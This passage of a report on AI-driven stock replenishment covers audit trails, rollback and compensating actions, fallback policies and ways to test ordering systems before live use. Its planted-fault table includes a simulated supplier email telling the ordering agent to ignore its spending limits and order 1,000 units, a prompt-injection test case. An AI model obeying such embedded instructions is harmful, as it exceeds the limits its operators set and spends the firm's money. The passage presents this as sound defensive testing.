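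If a vendor holds the logs, the firm may lose them when the contract ends, so the contract should let the firm export them in a usable format. It should also require the vendor to cooperate with audits, as Foley & Lardner advises.

Storing the audit trail costs little. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses an illustrative figure of 512 bytes per event, with the full documents stored elsewhere. At 20 events for each of 2,000 daily decisions, that is about 20 megabytes a day, or 7.5 gigabytes a year. If each decision also involves 50 kilobytes of prompts and responses, storing those adds about 37 gigabytes a year. Checking and recording each order also causes little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check an action and write a tamper-evident record before the action runs, which would add about 17 seconds to 2,000 orders sent one after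 another. Connecting the forecasting, ordering and email systems so that they share one decision number will probably be a far greater burden than the storage or the delay.

### Which rules require a record?

An ordinary retailer has considerable freedom in what it records about AI decisions, though tax and accounting law requires it to keep its purchase orders and invoices.

| Rule or standard | What it asks for | Does it bind an ordinary retailer? |
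|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic event logs throughout the system's life | Only if the system is high-risk, which stock ordering usually isn't |
| Audit of financial controls under US law | Evidence that approvals and limits worked, and who could change them | Only if it reports to the SEC |
| ISO/IEC 24970, on AI logging | Rules for what triggers a log entry, its contents, storage and access | No, unless a contract requires it |
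| ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management | An organisation-wide system for managing AI | No, unless a contract requires it |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let users monitor the system's operation. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, explains that the detailed minimum list of log fields applies only to remote biometric identification. Providers and users of high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, which would be too short for many supplier disputes.

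An audit of financial controls needs different evidence. The auditor might choose 25 orders and ask for proof that someone with authority approved each one under the limit then in force. The order for 1,000 units would pass, because the planner did approve it. The trail should also record changes to settings, to show that nobody raised the limit without permission.

The logging standard comes closest to a template. According to VDE's summary of the draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention all trigger log entries, which cover errors, retries, fallbacks and escalations. The draft sets no fixed format, so a retailer would still have to add forecasts and baseline orders. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached its final draft but was not yet complete in June. ISO/IEC 42001 is already available and applies to organisations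 of any size (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2026), but it covers how a firm manages AI in general rather than what each log entry contains.

A log can follow such rules and still omit what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors miss failures of delegation and oversight. In the example, a purely technical log would show a seemingly normal approval at 09:14. The planner's stated reason, "higher demand", reveals the mistake, and the copy of the screen shows what information the planner had at the time.

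## What can be undone once an order has gone out?

If someone searches the audit trail on 13 May, the firm learns about the mistaken order for 1,000 units a day after sending it. The goods are still a week away, but the supplier has already accepted the order. The firm may need to restore earlier software, repair its data or undo its commitment to the supplier. People call all three "rollback", so a firm can easily do one and assume that it has taken care of the others.

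### Software, data and commitments

Restoring an earlier model or setting is usually the quickest of the three, and an engineer can often do it in minutes. It is the right response when a software update caused the error, but it would not help after the forgotten promotion. The earlier forecasting model would be working from the same week of sales data, at 200 units a day with nothing to mark it as a promotion, and would probably raise its forecast too.

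Repairing data means correcting the wrong entries and everything the software has calculated from them. After the promotion, a planner has to mark the sales of 4 to 10 May as promotional and rerun the forecast. Restoring a backup is often wrong because it also erases the correct entries made since. Suppose somebody notices after three days that a worker entered the delivery of 100 units as 1,000. By then, the recorded inventory position has fallen from 1,880 to 1,580 and the real one from 980 to 680. Restoring the old figure of 980 would leave the record 300 units too high. The firm should instead subtract the 900 extra units from the current figure.

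Repairing the record doesn't replace the three orders the software failed to place. The software now orders 400 units, but 300 of them will arrive late. The safety stock covers 180 of those, so the shop can expect to lose about 120 sales.

Once a supplier accepts an order, the supplier's computer has its own record of it, so the firm cannot cancel the order by changing its own software or data. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents. An agent can always return to an earlier state of its context by deleting later text, but it can reverse only some of its actions in the outside world. An agent that deletes its memory of an order may place the order again.

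### How a rollback made Knight Capital's losses worse

Restoring old software can do harm if nobody has tested it recently. In 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a technician failed to install new code on one of eight servers. According to the SEC's 2013 order, staff tried to stop the losses by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still held old code that was once activated by a flag the new code had reused, so customer orders with that flag now triggered the fault there too.

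Knight had stopped using the old code in 2003. In 2005 it moved the function that stopped the code once it had filled a customer's order, and it never retested the code. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's case, without admitting or denying the findings.

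A similar failure could happen in replenishment if an update changes the format of the data. Suppose the new software records stock in cases of ten, so it stores a position of 980 units as 98. If an engineer restores the old software without converting the data, it treats the 98 cases as 98 units and orders 982. The firm should therefore stop sending orders before it restores anything, and keep each old version with the settings and data format it needs.

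### From draft to sale

Large buyers and suppliers usually exchange orders by electronic data interchange (EDI), using standard messages that computers can read. American firms mostly use X12, which identifies messages by number, while many firms elsewhere use EDIFACT, a United Nations standard that gives messages short names. The table follows the order for 1,000 units through both standards. The costs are illustrative and assume that the firm wants to keep 100 units and get rid of the other 900, which cost $9,000.

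| Stage | Message (X12 / EDIFACT) | How to undo the surplus | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | None | Change 1,000 to 100 | Nothing |
| Transmission | Order (850 / ORDERS) | Send a change (860 / ORDCHG) | Nothing if it arrives before acceptance |
| Supplier acceptance | Acknowledgement (855 / ORDRSP) | Ask the supplier to agree to a change, for a 10% fee | $900 |
| Shipment | Shipping notice (856 / DESADV) | Have the goods turned back, for a 25% fee | $2,250 |
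| Receipt | Receiving advice (861 / RECADV) | Return or sell off the goods at a 60% loss | $5,400 |
| Sale | None needed | Too late: customers have the goods | Any discount needed to sell them |

A supplier's computer may accept an order within minutes, so the firm can't count on cancelling for free once the order is sent. The firm also shouldn't mistake X12's separate 997 message for acceptance, since it confirms only that the supplier's computer received and could read the order. Some suppliers send no acknowledgement and just ship the goods, which can itself count as acceptance. The supply contract should therefore state when cancellation stops being free.

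Cancelling an order can cost far more than keeping the surplus. If the 900 surplus units won't spoil, holding them until they sell costs only about $22, while cancelling them costs $900. The fee is worth paying if the firm would otherwise lose more than a tenth of the goods' value, for instance through spoilage. If customers will buy 400 of the surplus units before they spoil, the firm should cancel only the other 500, for $500.

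### Holding orders until the cut-off

An order is cheapest to undo before it goes out, so it makes sense not to send it earlier than necessary. Suppose the system calculates orders at 6:00 and the supplier accepts them until 16:00 for delivery in eight days. If the firm holds its orders until 15:30, it can change them free of charge for nine and a half hours without delaying delivery. Waiting until 15:59 would be unwise, because a failed connection would leave no time to try again.

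A hold is useful only if a person or a program checks the orders before they go out. The software can recalculate each order just before release, using that day's sales. For example, a shop forecast to sell 200 units in a day might have sold only 60 by 15:30, which is half the number expected by then and normal for a day when 100 are sold. The software can then hold back the surplus and alert a planner.

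Holding orders overnight costs more, because it adds a day to the lead time. If the firm leaves the target at 1,080 units, the stock has to cover ten days instead of nine, and the chance of running out before the next delivery rises from about 2% to 20%. To keep the same protection, it must raise the target:

S = 10 × 100 + 2 × 30 × √10 ≈ 1,190 units.

Of the extra 110 units, 100 are on order rather than on the shelf. The other 10 are safety stock, which costs 20% of its value, or about $20, a year to hold. For 2,000 similar items, that comes to $40,000 a year. If catching the same mistakes a day later would mean paying $900 for each cancellation, the overnight hold pays for itself only if it catches at least 45 a year. Most firms would do better to hold every order until the cut-off but only unusual ones overnight.

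### Compensating actions

Once an order has gone out, the firm can't erase it and has to offset it with a new action, such as a cancellation or a return. Garcia-Molina and Salem developed this idea for databases in *SAGAS* (1987). A database normally treats a job as all or nothing and locks the records involved until the job is done. That works for a job that takes a second, but one that takes hours would hold up every other job that needs those records.

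They proposed splitting a long job into steps, T1 to Tn, and giving each step a compensating action, C1, C2 and so on. If every step succeeds, the job is complete. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Other jobs can use the records between steps, so a compensating action can't simply restore the old values. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, an airline system cancels a booking by subtracting one from the current number of bookings, because other customers may have booked seats in the meantime. The stock correction above subtracted 900 units for the same reason.

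In replenishment, the first step might reserve $10,000 of the budget, the second send the order and the third book warehouse space for the delivery. If the warehouse has no room for 1,000 units, the system cancels the order and then releases the budget. If it released the budget first, the money could go to other orders before the supplier refused the cancellation. The system could also keep the order and find space in another warehouse. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery, and it avoids the cancellation fee.

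### Undo for AI agents

Researchers have started applying these ideas to agents built on language models, which choose their steps as they go. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. A sensible first step is to sort actions before the agent can take them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) divides them into those that a later action can offset fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. An order to a supplier that allows no cancellations would belong in that group.

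The system in *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) carries out reversible actions at once and compensates for them if the job fails, but holds irreversible ones until the whole job is ready to complete. In one test, jobs that were going to fail each tried to send an email. With compensation alone, 400 of 500 emails went out, since nobody can unsend an email. Atomix sent none of them, and still sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. When the researchers deliberately labelled the emails from failing jobs as reversible, 300 of 500 went out, so the protection depends on somebody classifying each action correctly.

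They also gave GPT-4.1 simulated customer service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, the agent finished 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or loose ends, while most other methods managed 0% to 7%. Restoring a saved state and trying again did about as well, at 53%, but let out 200 of the 500 emails in the other test. The test had only 30 tasks, and real tools fail far less often, so the results are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often an agent would recover in practice.

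An agent may have no record of whether its order went through. Suppose the supplier's system accepts an order for 100 units but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent sends the order again, it may buy 200. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated such lost confirmations in 12 tasks, including payments and database changes. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered in only 47% of those cases when the confirmation was lost. Simple retrying caused duplicates in 53% of trials, and in 66% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer commercial model, so a better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

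The most effective remedy was to have the receiving services ignore repeated requests. When agents attached a unique code to each request but only some of the simulated services checked it, two commercial models recovered 33% of the time. When every service checked the code and ignored repeats, the models recovered 97% of the time and caused no duplicates. A firm should therefore ask its suppliers to reject repeated order numbers, and should also check for duplicates itself. If a supplier can't reject them, the agent should look up the order before trying again, which raised recovery from 43% to 75% on four of the tasks.

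Recovery was much harder when the fault struck halfway through a change, for example when a supplier's system had recorded only 20 of an order's 50 lines. In these cases, retrying without checking never worked, and checking before retrying worked only 26% of the time. Sah and colleagues used simulated services with one fault at a time, so recovery could be harder in a real outage that affects several systems.

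### When the cancellation fails

A compensating action can itself fail. The supplier may refuse to cancel because the lorry has left, or the cancellation message may get lost. Garcia-Molina and Salem recognised that the system can then neither complete the job nor reverse it. They suggested preparing an alternative action in advance or handing the problem to a person, which they admitted was inelegant but considered practical. For the surplus units, the alternative might be to redirect the lorry to another warehouse.

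In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) tested a system that logs an agent's actions, pairs each with a compensating action and reports to the user if the compensation fails. In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while ordinary agents with no separate recovery system failed every time. With the more capable GPT-5.4, RAC failed in all three runs. Three runs are too few to show which model is better, but the failures show that such a system can't guarantee a clean reversal.

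RAC also treats an action as having no side effects if it can't find a way to compensate for it. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It would be dangerous in replenishment, where the system might treat an emailed order as harmless just because nobody had defined how to cancel it. An action with no known remedy should wait for a person's approval.

The researchers compared RAC with *SagaLLM* (2025), an earlier system that plans an agent's steps and their compensating actions in advance. SagaLLM passed the flight test in one of three runs with Gemini. In another test, without limits on time or cost, it kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. The comparison may be unfair, because the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it. But an agent that can cancel orders at a 10% fee needs a limit on cancellations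 as well as purchases.

The stock record needs a separate status for a cancellation that the supplier hasn't confirmed. If the software removes the 900 units as soon as it sends the request and the supplier refuses, the record omits a surplus that will still arrive. If it keeps counting them and the supplier takes three days to agree, the software skips three orders and the shop again loses about 120 sales. A planner can avoid this by phoning the supplier that morning. If the supplier can't give an answer, the firm could order the usual 100 units a day while it waits. If the supplier then refuses after three days, the surplus is still 900 units, whereas skipping those orders would have cut it to 600. Mohammadi and colleagues' Atomix marks failed compensations as unresolved and shows them to the operator, which is a good rule for cancellations too.

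### Cancelling many orders at once

Cancelling many orders moves part of the problem to suppliers. Suppose the supplier had treated the order for 1,000 units as the new level of demand and used the same ordering rule as the shop. Its target would have risen by 9 × 900 = 8,100 units, and it would have ordered 9,100 units from the factory. When the shop cancels 900, the supplier has ordered 9,000 more units than it needs. If the supplier pays the factory $8 a unit and can cancel for a 10% fee, it owes $7,200, eight times the fee it received from the shop. After this, the supplier may ask for higher fees or longer lead times.

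Changing the delivery dates can hurt the supplier less than cancelling the order. The shop needs about 100 units a day, so it could take the 1,000 units in ten daily deliveries and skip its next nine orders. The shop then avoids a surplus, and the supplier still sells everything it expected to sell. The 860 message can change dates as well as quantities. Staggering the deliveries won't work if the goods would spoil in the supplier's warehouse, unless the supplier can also delay making them.

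If many orders are wrong, the firm should send each supplier one list of changes, with the goods due to ship soonest at the top. Hundreds of separate emergency emails, like those from the Stockholm café's agent, would leave a supplier unable to tell which changes were urgent.

### Why switching the system off isn't enough

Suppose a firm switches off its ordering system for five days and has nothing to replace it. Customers keep buying, but deliveries of earlier orders continue for a week, so the shelf looks normal while the system is off. When the system comes back, it orders 600 units to make up the difference, but they take eight days to arrive. The shelf runs empty nearly five days after the restart, when people may have forgotten that the system was off, and stays empty for just over three days. The firm loses around 320 sales, or $960 in profit.

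If 2,000 similar items each need six times their usual order on the morning of the restart, the orders will exceed approval thresholds and spending limits, and the suppliers may not have the goods.

The firm therefore needs a fallback policy that starts placing orders as soon as the main system stops. It should run on separate software and be simple enough for a planner to check by hand. The table gives an illustrative version for the example item.

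| Question | Fallback rule |
|---|---|
| What starts it? | An automatic stop, or any planner |
| How much does it order? | Enough to reach a fixed target of 1,080 units, based on last year's average demand |
| What if the stock record is unreliable? | 100 units a day for up to a week, while staff count the shelf |
| Which limits still apply? | No more than 190 units an order without approval, and a position of at most 1,500 |
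| What about promotions and new items? | A planner enters these orders by hand |
| Who may switch the main system back on? | Only the supply manager, after checking the open orders |

The second quantity rule is needed because the formula would repeat the mistake if phantom inventory had caused the stop. Ordering a fixed 100 units avoids this but doesn't respond to sales, so the chance of running out on a given day rises from about 2% to about 7% after a week. That risk is acceptable while staff count the shelves, but not permanently.

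Any planner should be able to start the fallback without permission, because a needless switch does little harm, while a delay may let more bad orders go out. The firm also needs someone on duty whenever the system sends orders, including at weekends. According to the SEC, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

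### Reconciling open orders

Before the fallback places its first order, it needs a list of what is already on the way, or it will buy the same goods twice. The firm should ask suppliers for their lists of open orders and compare them with its own, which may be part of what went wrong. An order that appears only on a supplier's list could be a duplicate or one emailed outside the ordering system. An order that appears only on the firm's list may never have reached the supplier.

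The planner can then deal with the orders by stage, starting with accepted orders that are about to ship, because in the example the cost of cancelling rises from $900 to $2,250 when the lorry leaves. For each of these orders, the planner compares the cost of cancelling with the expected loss from keeping the goods. Drafts can wait because they can be deleted at no cost. Until an order's status is clear, the planner should set that item's quantity by hand.

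### Rehearsing the switch

A firm won't know whether its fallback works until it has used it. It could run 20 of its 2,000 items on the fallback for a week every three months, choosing a different group each time. It should place real orders during these tests, because a simulation can't show whether suppliers receive them. Staff should measure how long the switch takes, check that the fallback takes account of stock already on order, and compare its orders with what the main system would have ordered. They can also arrange with one supplier to place and cancel a small order, to test the change message and the reply.

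Engineers should practise restoring old software and data on a separate copy of the system that isn't connected to suppliers. Rehearsals can also cause losses. In October 2011, ten months before its larger failure, Knight used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and one of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday. The SEC put the loss at nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist but didn't ask more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems. A retailer that rehearses with invented stock figures should remove them before the next order run, then have a second person check the recorded stock of a few items against the shelves.

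## How can the system be tested before it places real orders?

Finding an ordering system's faults before it can spend money is cheaper than relying on a fallback to limit the damage. The main difficulty is that past sales depend on past stock. The firm's records show what happened after the old system ordered 100 units, but not what would have happened if a new system had ordered 60 or 300. Only a live trial fully solves this problem, but it can be expensive if the system is bad, so a firm should begin with tests that cost little when the system fails.

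### Replaying past data

In a replay, the new system works through past days as if they were happening now. For example, it receives the data available on the morning of 1 March and proposes an order. The software adds the order to a simulated stock record, subtracts that day's demand and moves on to 2 March. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) tested ordering policies at Amazon this way in *Deep Inventory Management*. They treated demand, prices, costs and delivery times as outside the retailer's control, so they could test any number of policies on one product's history.

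The firm has to estimate demand on days when an item sold out. An online shop can count the people who viewed the product while it was unavailable. If C is the share of views that normally lead to a sale, then

estimated demand = units sold + C × views while out of stock.

Suppose the example item sells 30 units before running out, 1,400 people then view its page, and C is 5%. Estimated demand is 30 + 0.05 × 1,400 = 100 units. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used this method with data from Tmall, Alibaba's online shopping platform. A physical shop has no page views, but it can extrapolate from the time of day when the shelf emptied, provided its stock record shows that time correctly.

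Madeka and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a replay can mislead. If a firm replays m policies on n products over T periods, and the result in each period can vary by at most r, then with probability of at least 1 − δ every policy's average result per product is within

T × r × √(ln(2m ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

of its true expected value. With 10 policies, 2,000 products and δ at 5%, the margin is 3.9% of the largest possible difference. If an item's daily result can range from a loss of $1,000 to a profit of $300, that is still $50 a day. Four times as many products would halve it. The proof assumes that products are independent, that the records are complete and that orders don't affect demand or deliveries, so the real error may be larger.

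A replay can also give the system information that nobody had at the time. Suppose marketing adds the forgotten promotion to the calendar on 13 May, and the firm later replays 12 May from its current database. The system finds the promotion, orders 100 units and passes a test that it would have failed on the day. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using only information that would have been available in practice. That is harder with a language model, because its training text may describe events after the replayed day.

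Replay is most useful for rejecting bad designs. Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to train models on replayed data from July to September 2024. They then tested the models on data from February to April 2025. One version chose order quantities freely. Another set a target for total stock, like the base-stock formula, and scaled it to each product's past and forecast demand. With the free version, the share of days that products were out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher, and stock was held about six days longer. Because the test used past data, Alibaba could reject that version without losing any sales.

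### Simulating what the records leave out

A replay can't show how a supplier would have responded to an order that nobody placed. A supplier that always delivered 100 units might have only 150 available when the new system orders 300. In their replay, Madeka and colleagues assumed that suppliers delivered every order in full, and warned that shortfalls could make a comparison of policies meaningless. If suppliers often deliver too little, a policy that always buys more may do better in practice simply because it holds more spare stock.

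*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023) simulates deliveries with a model trained on past orders for 250,000 products. For each order, the model generates plausible deliveries, which may arrive in several parts or fall short of the amount ordered. The researchers compared two ordering policies in this simulator. The policy trained with simpler deliveries earned about 10% more than a base-stock rule, and the one trained with the model's more realistic deliveries earned about 18% more. The test favoured the second policy, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same model of deliveries.

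Xie and colleagues trained with fixed delivery times and concluded from experience that easier training outweighed the loss of realism. A firm can train on a simple simulator and still test on a realistic one. The test should include late deliveries, because otherwise it can't show how the system copes with them.

A simulator may also become less accurate once a new policy starts ordering differently. Andaz and colleagues checked for this in a live trial by comparing the delivery model's accuracy under the new and old policies. One of 25 comparisons showed a significant difference, about as many as chance alone would produce.

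The simulation should also compare the system with strong ordering rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites research in which deep reinforcement learning matched good ordering rules on some classic problems only after extensive tuning, and often performed worse than specialised rules. Engineers also need to find the cause of bad results. *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025) describes a design that uses its sales forecast directly to set stock targets, so engineers can check whether a bad target came from a bad forecast.

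Tests of an ordering agent should also include simulated emails and promotion calendars. The benchmark in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* gives agents product descriptions and dates. Like the classroom game, it shows them demand even when the shelf is empty. It therefore does not test how an agent would handle a pushy supplier or a week of lost sales.

### Planting faults

A firm can also use a simulator to test how the system responds to wrong inputs. The firm plants a fault in a copy of the system connected only to simulated suppliers, then checks the order, the stock record and every outgoing message. The table gives five faults for the example item, which has an inventory position of 980 units and needs an order of 100.

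| Planted fault | What a bad system does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The record shows the same delivery of 100 units twice | Counts 1,080 units and orders nothing | Reject the second entry because the delivery number is the same, and order 100 |
| Yesterday's sales file is missing | Assumes no sales, counts 1,080 units and orders nothing | Stop, alert a planner and let the fallback policy order |
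| The calendar lists a promotion that isn't happening | Doubles the forecast and orders 1,000 units | Hold the order until marketing confirms the promotion |
| A supplier's email says the minimum order is now 1,000 and tells the agent to ignore its limits | Orders 1,000 units or accepts the new terms by email | Order 100 on the contract terms and report the email |
| A supplier never answers a request to cancel 900 units | Deletes the units from the record or keeps sending requests | Mark the units as unresolved and alert a planner |

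Each test needs a matching case without the fault. Otherwise, a system that stops at every email and promotion would pass every test but be useless in a shop. The matching case for the false promotion is a real promotion, for which the system should order extra stock in time.

The firm should also record which part of the system caught each fault. If the agent believes the supplier's email and tries to order 1,000 units, a hard limit may block the order, but the agent has still failed the test, because an email asking for 120 units might have succeeded. The firm can run the agent in the simulator with and without the limits to see which faults the agent avoids on its own.

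A fixed formula needs only one run for each set of inputs, but an agent's answers vary, so it needs many runs with differently worded emails. If an agent obeys a planted instruction one time in 20, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will all miss the problem. Once the system handles single faults, the firm can combine them, for example by removing the sales file during a real promotion.

### Why shadow mode can mislead

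In shadow mode, the new system receives live data and records the orders it would place, while the old system continues to place the real ones. This can reveal problems that don't appear in tidy historical data, such as a sales file that arrives after the morning's order run. But it doesn't test how the new system responds to the results of its own orders, because those orders are never placed.

Suppose a firm tests two systems in shadow mode. The first is a learned model that calculates order quantities directly from sales, and it always orders 10% more than customers bought the day before. The second uses the base-stock formula with a forecast of 110 units instead of 100, so its target is 90 units too high. Customers buy exactly 100 units a day, and the old system's orders keep the real inventory position at 980 every morning.

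| Day | Learned model: shadow order | Learned model: surplus if live | Formula: shadow order | Formula: order if live | Formula: surplus if live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 190 | 190 | 90 |
| 2 | 110 | 20 | 190 | 100 | 90 |
| 3 | 110 | 30 | 190 | 100 | 90 |
| 4 | 110 | 40 | 190 | 100 | 90 |
| 5 | 110 | 50 | 190 | 100 | 90 |
| 30 | 110 | 300 | 190 | 100 | 90 |

If both systems placed real orders, the learned model would have a surplus of 300 units after a month, worth $3,000 and still growing, while the formula's surplus would have stayed at 90. The learned model looks much better in shadow mode because its orders are wrong by 10 units a day and the formula's are wrong by 90. The formula proposes the same 90 extra units every morning only because its shadow orders are never placed.

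A better learned model might respond to the surplus by ordering less, but shadow mode can't show whether it would, because the surplus never appears in the data. Shadow mode also hides the effect of orders that are too small. The old system keeps the shelf full, so the new system's data never include the lost sales that would lower its forecast.

The firm can correct much of this by giving the shadow system its own simulated stock record, as in a replay. Each day the software adds the shadow orders to this record and subtracts real sales. After 30 days, the learned model's simulated stock position would be 300 units too high, and its next order would show whether it corrects for the excess. Real sales are a good measure of demand as long as the real shelf has stock. The firm still has to assume how suppliers would have responded to the shadow orders.

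### Approving every order

Next, the firm can let the system propose real orders and have a planner approve each one. Suppliers now receive the approved orders, so the firm learns whether the messages work and whether deliveries match the simulation.

The planner's corrections can hide faults, though. If the planner cuts every order for 110 units to 100, the surplus never builds up, just as in shadow mode. The firm should therefore record each proposal before the planner changes it, and keep updating the imaginary stock record with the uncorrected orders.

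Agreement between the planner and the system is weak evidence that either is right. In the example, the duty planner approved the order for 1,000 units, which would have counted as agreement. Planners may also adjust their judgement toward a number they have seen. To avoid this, the planner can choose quantities for a sample of orders before seeing the system's proposals, and the firm can later compare both with what customers bought.

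No planner has time to check 2,000 orders a day, so most firms can check orders for only a small group of items. That group should include slow sellers and perishables as well as easy items.

### Who gets the new system?

In a live trial, the new system orders some items by itself while the old one orders the rest. Managers should assign items to the two groups at random. If they choose, they may pick the items with the worst results for the new system, and some of those would have improved anyway once a run of bad luck ended.

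Alibaba's results show how much the choice of products for a trial can matter. In July 2024 it tried its new system on the 10% of imported products where it saw the most room for improvement. Compared with the other 90%, the time a unit stayed in stock fell by an average of 9.53 days. When Alibaba extended the system to all imported products in April 2025, Xie and colleagues put the improvement at one day. A firm that had budgeted for nine days would have greatly overestimated the gain, though selection may not explain the whole difference because the season and the method of comparison also changed.

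Randomising by item gives a firm many items to compare, but the items can affect one another. Suppose the new system runs out of one brand of coffee and loses 40 sales a day, 30 of which go to a rival brand that the old system orders. The trial shows a gap of 70 units a day between the two brands, although the firm has lost only 10 sales. Shared storage can bias the result in the new system's favour. If a warehouse has room for 200 more units and the new system uses 150 of those spaces, its items will be in stock more often and the other items less often. The new system loses that advantage when it orders everything.

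In an appendix, Madeka and colleagues list shared limits on deliveries, storage, capital and total units, but their main model leaves these limits out. In a trial, items that share such limits or substitute for one another can affect each other's results. A firm can reduce this interference by assigning substitutes, such as all brands of coffee, to the same trial group and giving each trial group its own storage space and budget. The trial then has fewer independent units to compare. If 2,000 items form 400 sets of substitutes, the firm randomly assigns 400 sets instead of 2,000 items, so it has to run the trial longer or accept a less precise answer.

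Randomising by shop keeps substitute products under the same system, unless customers go to another branch. But the shops may still share a warehouse, and a chain with 20 shops has few to compare. The firm can also alternate the two systems over time and choose at random which goes first. However, one system's orders still affect stock after the switch to the other. In the example, delivering and selling the surplus takes 17 days. If the firm discards the first 17 days after each switch, a six-week period leaves 25 days of usable results.

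### How long to run it and what to measure

The same delays set a minimum length for any live trial. In a three-week trial of the example item, only the orders from the first four days would have had 17 days to show their effects. Twelve weeks would be more informative, particularly if they included a promotion, and seasonal goods need a full season. The firm should also value the stock left at the end realistically. If it ignores leftover stock, a system that fills the warehouse in the last week will look good.

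Xie and colleagues measured the stockout rate and turnover time, and improving one tends to worsen the other. The stockout rate is the share of days that end with the item out of stock. Turnover time is average end-of-day stock divided by average daily sales, so an average of 180 units left and 100 sold gives 1.8 days. Alibaba trained its models to treat a cut of one percentage point in the stockout rate as worth about as much as a two-day cut in turnover time. A firm should fix such a weighting before the trial, or its managers will be tempted to choose the measure that favours the result they want.

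Averages can also hide serious failures. If 199 items each gain $10 a week and one loses $1,500, the average item still gains $2.45. The firm should therefore report the largest losses and longest stockouts, along with waste, cancellations and late changes to orders. Andaz and colleagues report that order quantities rose by 31.1% in one Amazon trial, although sales did not change significantly. A retailer that measured only its own stock and revenue would have missed this increase, though its suppliers might have noticed it.

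### What companies have found

Few retailers publish such trials. JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, ran the field experiments reported in *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* (2023) and *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It has also deployed the planning agent described in *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The American department store chain Macy's is expanding a pilot of AI forecasting, according to *Macy’s rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool* (Stroh, 2026).

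| Deployment | Comparison | Reported result | Language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first trial | 10,000 products, randomised, 26 weeks | 12% less stock, no significant change in revenue | No |
| Amazon, two later trials | Thousands of products, randomised, several months | Sales up 3.4% and 1.8%, stock up 11.1% and 3.3% | No |
| JD.com, 2020 | 6,097 volunteered item-warehouse pairs and a matched group, one month | Total inventory cost 40% lower | No |
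| JD.com, September 2025 | 3,899 item-warehouse pairs, with a control group, one month | Holding cost 30% lower, in-stock rate up 2.29% | No |
| Alibaba, July 2024 | Hand-picked 10% of imported products against the rest | Turnover time 9.53 days shorter, stockout rate down 0.83% | No |
| Alibaba, April 2025 | All imported and 87% of domestic products, against a simulation of the old system | Turnover time one to two days shorter, stockouts unchanged | No |
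| JD.com planning agent | Its own earlier performance | Analysis time about 40% shorter, stock fulfilment up 2–3% | Yes |
| Macy's, 2026 | Pilot, now expanding | Goal of better in-stock levels | Unclear |

The three Amazon trials have the strongest design, and they show that live results can differ greatly from a replay. In a replay of 19 weeks from 2019, the first Amazon policy earned over 20% more than a base-stock rule. In the live trial it held less stock, but Andaz and colleagues found no significant change in the same measure of earnings. The replay's simple assumptions about deliveries may explain part of the gap, and a live trial may be too noisy to detect a modest gain. Andaz and colleagues' own policy, trained with more realistic deliveries, raised earnings by 3.5% and 2.7% in the later trials, far less than the 18% in simulation. Before the third trial, the team expected the policy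 to hold about as much stock as the old system, but it held 3.3% more.

JD.com's 2020 experiment used items that staff had volunteered, so the researchers matched them with others that had similar demand and delivery times. They then compared how much each group's costs changed, a method called difference-in-differences. The test group's average total cost was 743 lower than the control group's during the trial, in the study's cost units, but it had already been 106 lower the month before, so the estimated saving from the new system was 637. Other differences between the groups could still have affected this estimate, for instance if the staff who volunteered items also managed their stock more carefully.

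The 2025 experiment covered meat snacks, cakes and egg snacks. Zhao and colleagues used the same method to separate the system's effect from changes over time. Their summary mentions a control group but not random assignment. The trial ended on 1 October, before Singles' Day, China's major online sale in November, so the live results don't show how the system handles peak demand.

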